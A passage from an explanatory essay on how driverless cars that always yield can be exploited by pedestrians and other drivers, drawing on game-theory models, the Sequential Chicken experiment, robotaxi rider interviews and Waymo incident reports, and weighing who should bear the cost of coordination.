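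Avoidance is easier to justify than a decoy, because it creates no false belief and bystanders can't be misled by a movement they don't see. In a public place, which intention the robot hides also matters. It can conceal which door it is going to while still showing clearly on which side it will pass someone in the corridor.

### Why a car that always yields is easy to exploit

People can also take advantage of a machine whose intentions are easy to read. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, the urban planning researcher Millard-Ball compares a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, even when they have the right of way, because they would suffer far more in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. They know that a driverless car will be neither, so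 they have less reason to give way to it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pedestrian would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hit to avoid waiting. If 1 in 10,000 human drivers would fail to stop but only 1 in 10 million driverless cars would, the pedestrian waits for human drivers and steps out in front of driverless cars.

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models the encounter as a sequence in which the pedestrian decides whether to cross and the car then decides whether to brake. Game theorists solve such games backwards, starting with the car's decision. Once someone is in the road, braking is better for the car than a collision, so it brakes. A pedestrian who foresees this can step out safely, as long as the car has room to stop. The same reasoning applies to an attentive human driver, but pedestrians are less willing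 to step out in front of human drivers because they can't be sure the driver is paying attention.

A pedestrian who steps out because the car always yields is exploiting the car's rule, not correcting the car in the sense of corrigibility. The weakness comes from always yielding, and legibility makes it worse only by helping people discover the rule. A car that clearly shows when it won't yield is just as legible.

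Millard-Ball predicts that driverless cars will be slow in dense city centres, where more people may walk or cycle instead. Cyclists could safely ride in the middle of the lane, and driverless cars might even cut in front of each other. According to TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*, Millard-Ball concedes that this would require pedestrians to recognise driverless cars, or few human drivers to be left. The turquoise marker lamps that regulators are considering would make the cars easier to recognise.

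Some of this would not be exploitation. A pedestrian who confidently uses a marked crossing is only taking the right of way that the law already gives them but drivers often ignore.

### What happens with real cars

The argument began as theory, and UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reported that Millard-Ball had not yet tested it by stepping in front of a driverless car. There is now some evidence that drivers take advantage of such cars. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders described robotaxis as overly cautious. One said that a robotaxi doesn't dare to compete for lanes and that "other cars dare to cut in front of it". Another complained that it keeps letting others go. These are passengers' impressions, though, and people in a slow car may be especially likely to notice vehicles that get ahead of them.

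Other reports suggest that pedestrians don't yet have the confidence the argument requires. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet (about 4 metres) of a two-year-old who had fallen in a San Francisco crosswalk. Her father says it nearly ran her over, while Waymo says it wouldn't have hit her. If Waymo is right, the car yielded as it should have, but the father couldn't tell that it would. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found other close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, even though Waymo's data show fewer serious injury crashes than with human drivers.

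Earlier, clearer braking would have spared the father a fright, but it would also remove some of the doubt that keeps other people from stepping into the road. None of these accounts compares how often people step in front of driverless and human-driven cars, so we can't use them to test Millard-Ball's prediction.

### Making a yielding car harder to exploit

One response is for the car to slow down only for people who have priority or have started to cross, and otherwise to keep its speed and make this obvious. Tian and colleagues' experiment suggests that a steady speed deters people from crossing when the time gap is short. But it won't deter someone who is certain that the car will brake for anyone in the road.

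Cities could also respond with enforcement, by removing crossings, putting up fences and fining more jaywalkers. This would keep traffic moving but make things worse for people on foot. Millard-Ball also describes the opposite policy, in which cities welcome the change, create more streets for pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge of commercial districts.

The most controversial response is for the car to occasionally refuse to yield. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a car and a pedestrian repeatedly choose whether to go fast or slow as they approach the same point. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. The small remaining chance that the car will keep going gives the pedestrian a reason to yield.

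Twenty-seven people each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle that used the model. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle won the rest. The pattern of yielding fitted the model well, but only if pedestrians considered a conflict as bad as losing 3 seconds, which is far too low a value for a real collision. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, participants had to take tiny steps, and they knew that a person on board could stop it.

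The operator had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Three cases are few, but they illustrate Millard-Ball's point that people take more liberties when they are sure a vehicle will stop. The experiment had no always-yielding vehicle for comparison, so it can't show that people exploit firmer vehicles less.

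Camara and Fox (2020) propose using the discomfort people feel when a vehicle comes too close, instead of the threat of a collision, and estimate this discomfort from encounters between pedestrians and human drivers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that waiting delays a pedestrian by 5 seconds and an uncomfortably close pass is as unpleasant as a 40-second delay. If the car passes that close one time in five, stepping out is on average as bad as an 8-second delay, so the pedestrian does better to wait.

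Even so, the car would be frightening people on purpose, and some of them may be children who fall over. Firmness can also make the car harder to read. Soni and Fox's vehicle made a new, partly random choice every half second during a conflict, so it had no stable intention to show. A car could instead decide at random, once and well before the crossing, whether to yield, and then signal that decision clearly, so that people could read its intention every time even though it would not always yield.

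### Who should bear the cost of coordination?

When a car brakes early to be legible, its passengers bear most of the burden. Fences and firm driving shift the burden to pedestrians. Other drivers can also bear some of it. According to TransportXtra, Millard-Ball said that in almost all collisions involving Google's self-driving cars, a driver had hit the car from behind, surprised that it had stopped for a pedestrian.

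Game theory can find a stable division of these burdens, but not necessarily a fair one. Soni and Fox note that when the Sequential Chicken model is adjusted for a car being stronger than a pedestrian, the car yields less and the pedestrian yields as often as before. The car wins more conflicts because it has less to lose. Many people would think that the heavier and more dangerous party should give way more often.

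Sadigh argues for influencing other road users. Human drivers already do this, for example when they nudge into a lane and the cars there slow down. Software that treats people as moving obstacles also affects what they do, but ignores that effect in its planning. If a car will affect people anyway, it seems better to plan for a safe outcome than to leave it to chance.

Sadigh's work on whole road networks shows that passengers in automated cars can be the ones who give up time to improve traffic. In simulations, some automated cars took longer routes to relieve congestion, and average delay was a quarter of that in the worst case with everyone choosing routes selfishly. These passengers can choose the longer route in return for a lower fare.

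A planner that makes a self-driving car reverse at a junction to let a human driver go first can also make that driver brake so that the car's own passengers arrive sooner. The driver can't see which of these the company has chosen to reward. A pushy human driver affects a few people a day, whereas one company's software may drive thousands of cars. If its model of human drivers is wrong, every car will make the same mistake. People who don't know that a car is influencing their behaviour can't object to the influence or notice when it stops being for their benefit.

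Companies could partly answer this objection by publishing the rules their cars follow. Publishing a rule of always yielding would invite exploitation, but a rule of yielding only to those who have priority, and making that clear to everyone else, would still work for most people if everyone knew it. Backing up at a junction to let another driver go first would also still work, because a driver who knows why the car is reversing has even more reason to go.

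The feint fails this test. A speeding driver who knows that driverless cars sometimes lurch forward and then wait has less reason to brake, even though the next car to move forward may really be crossing.
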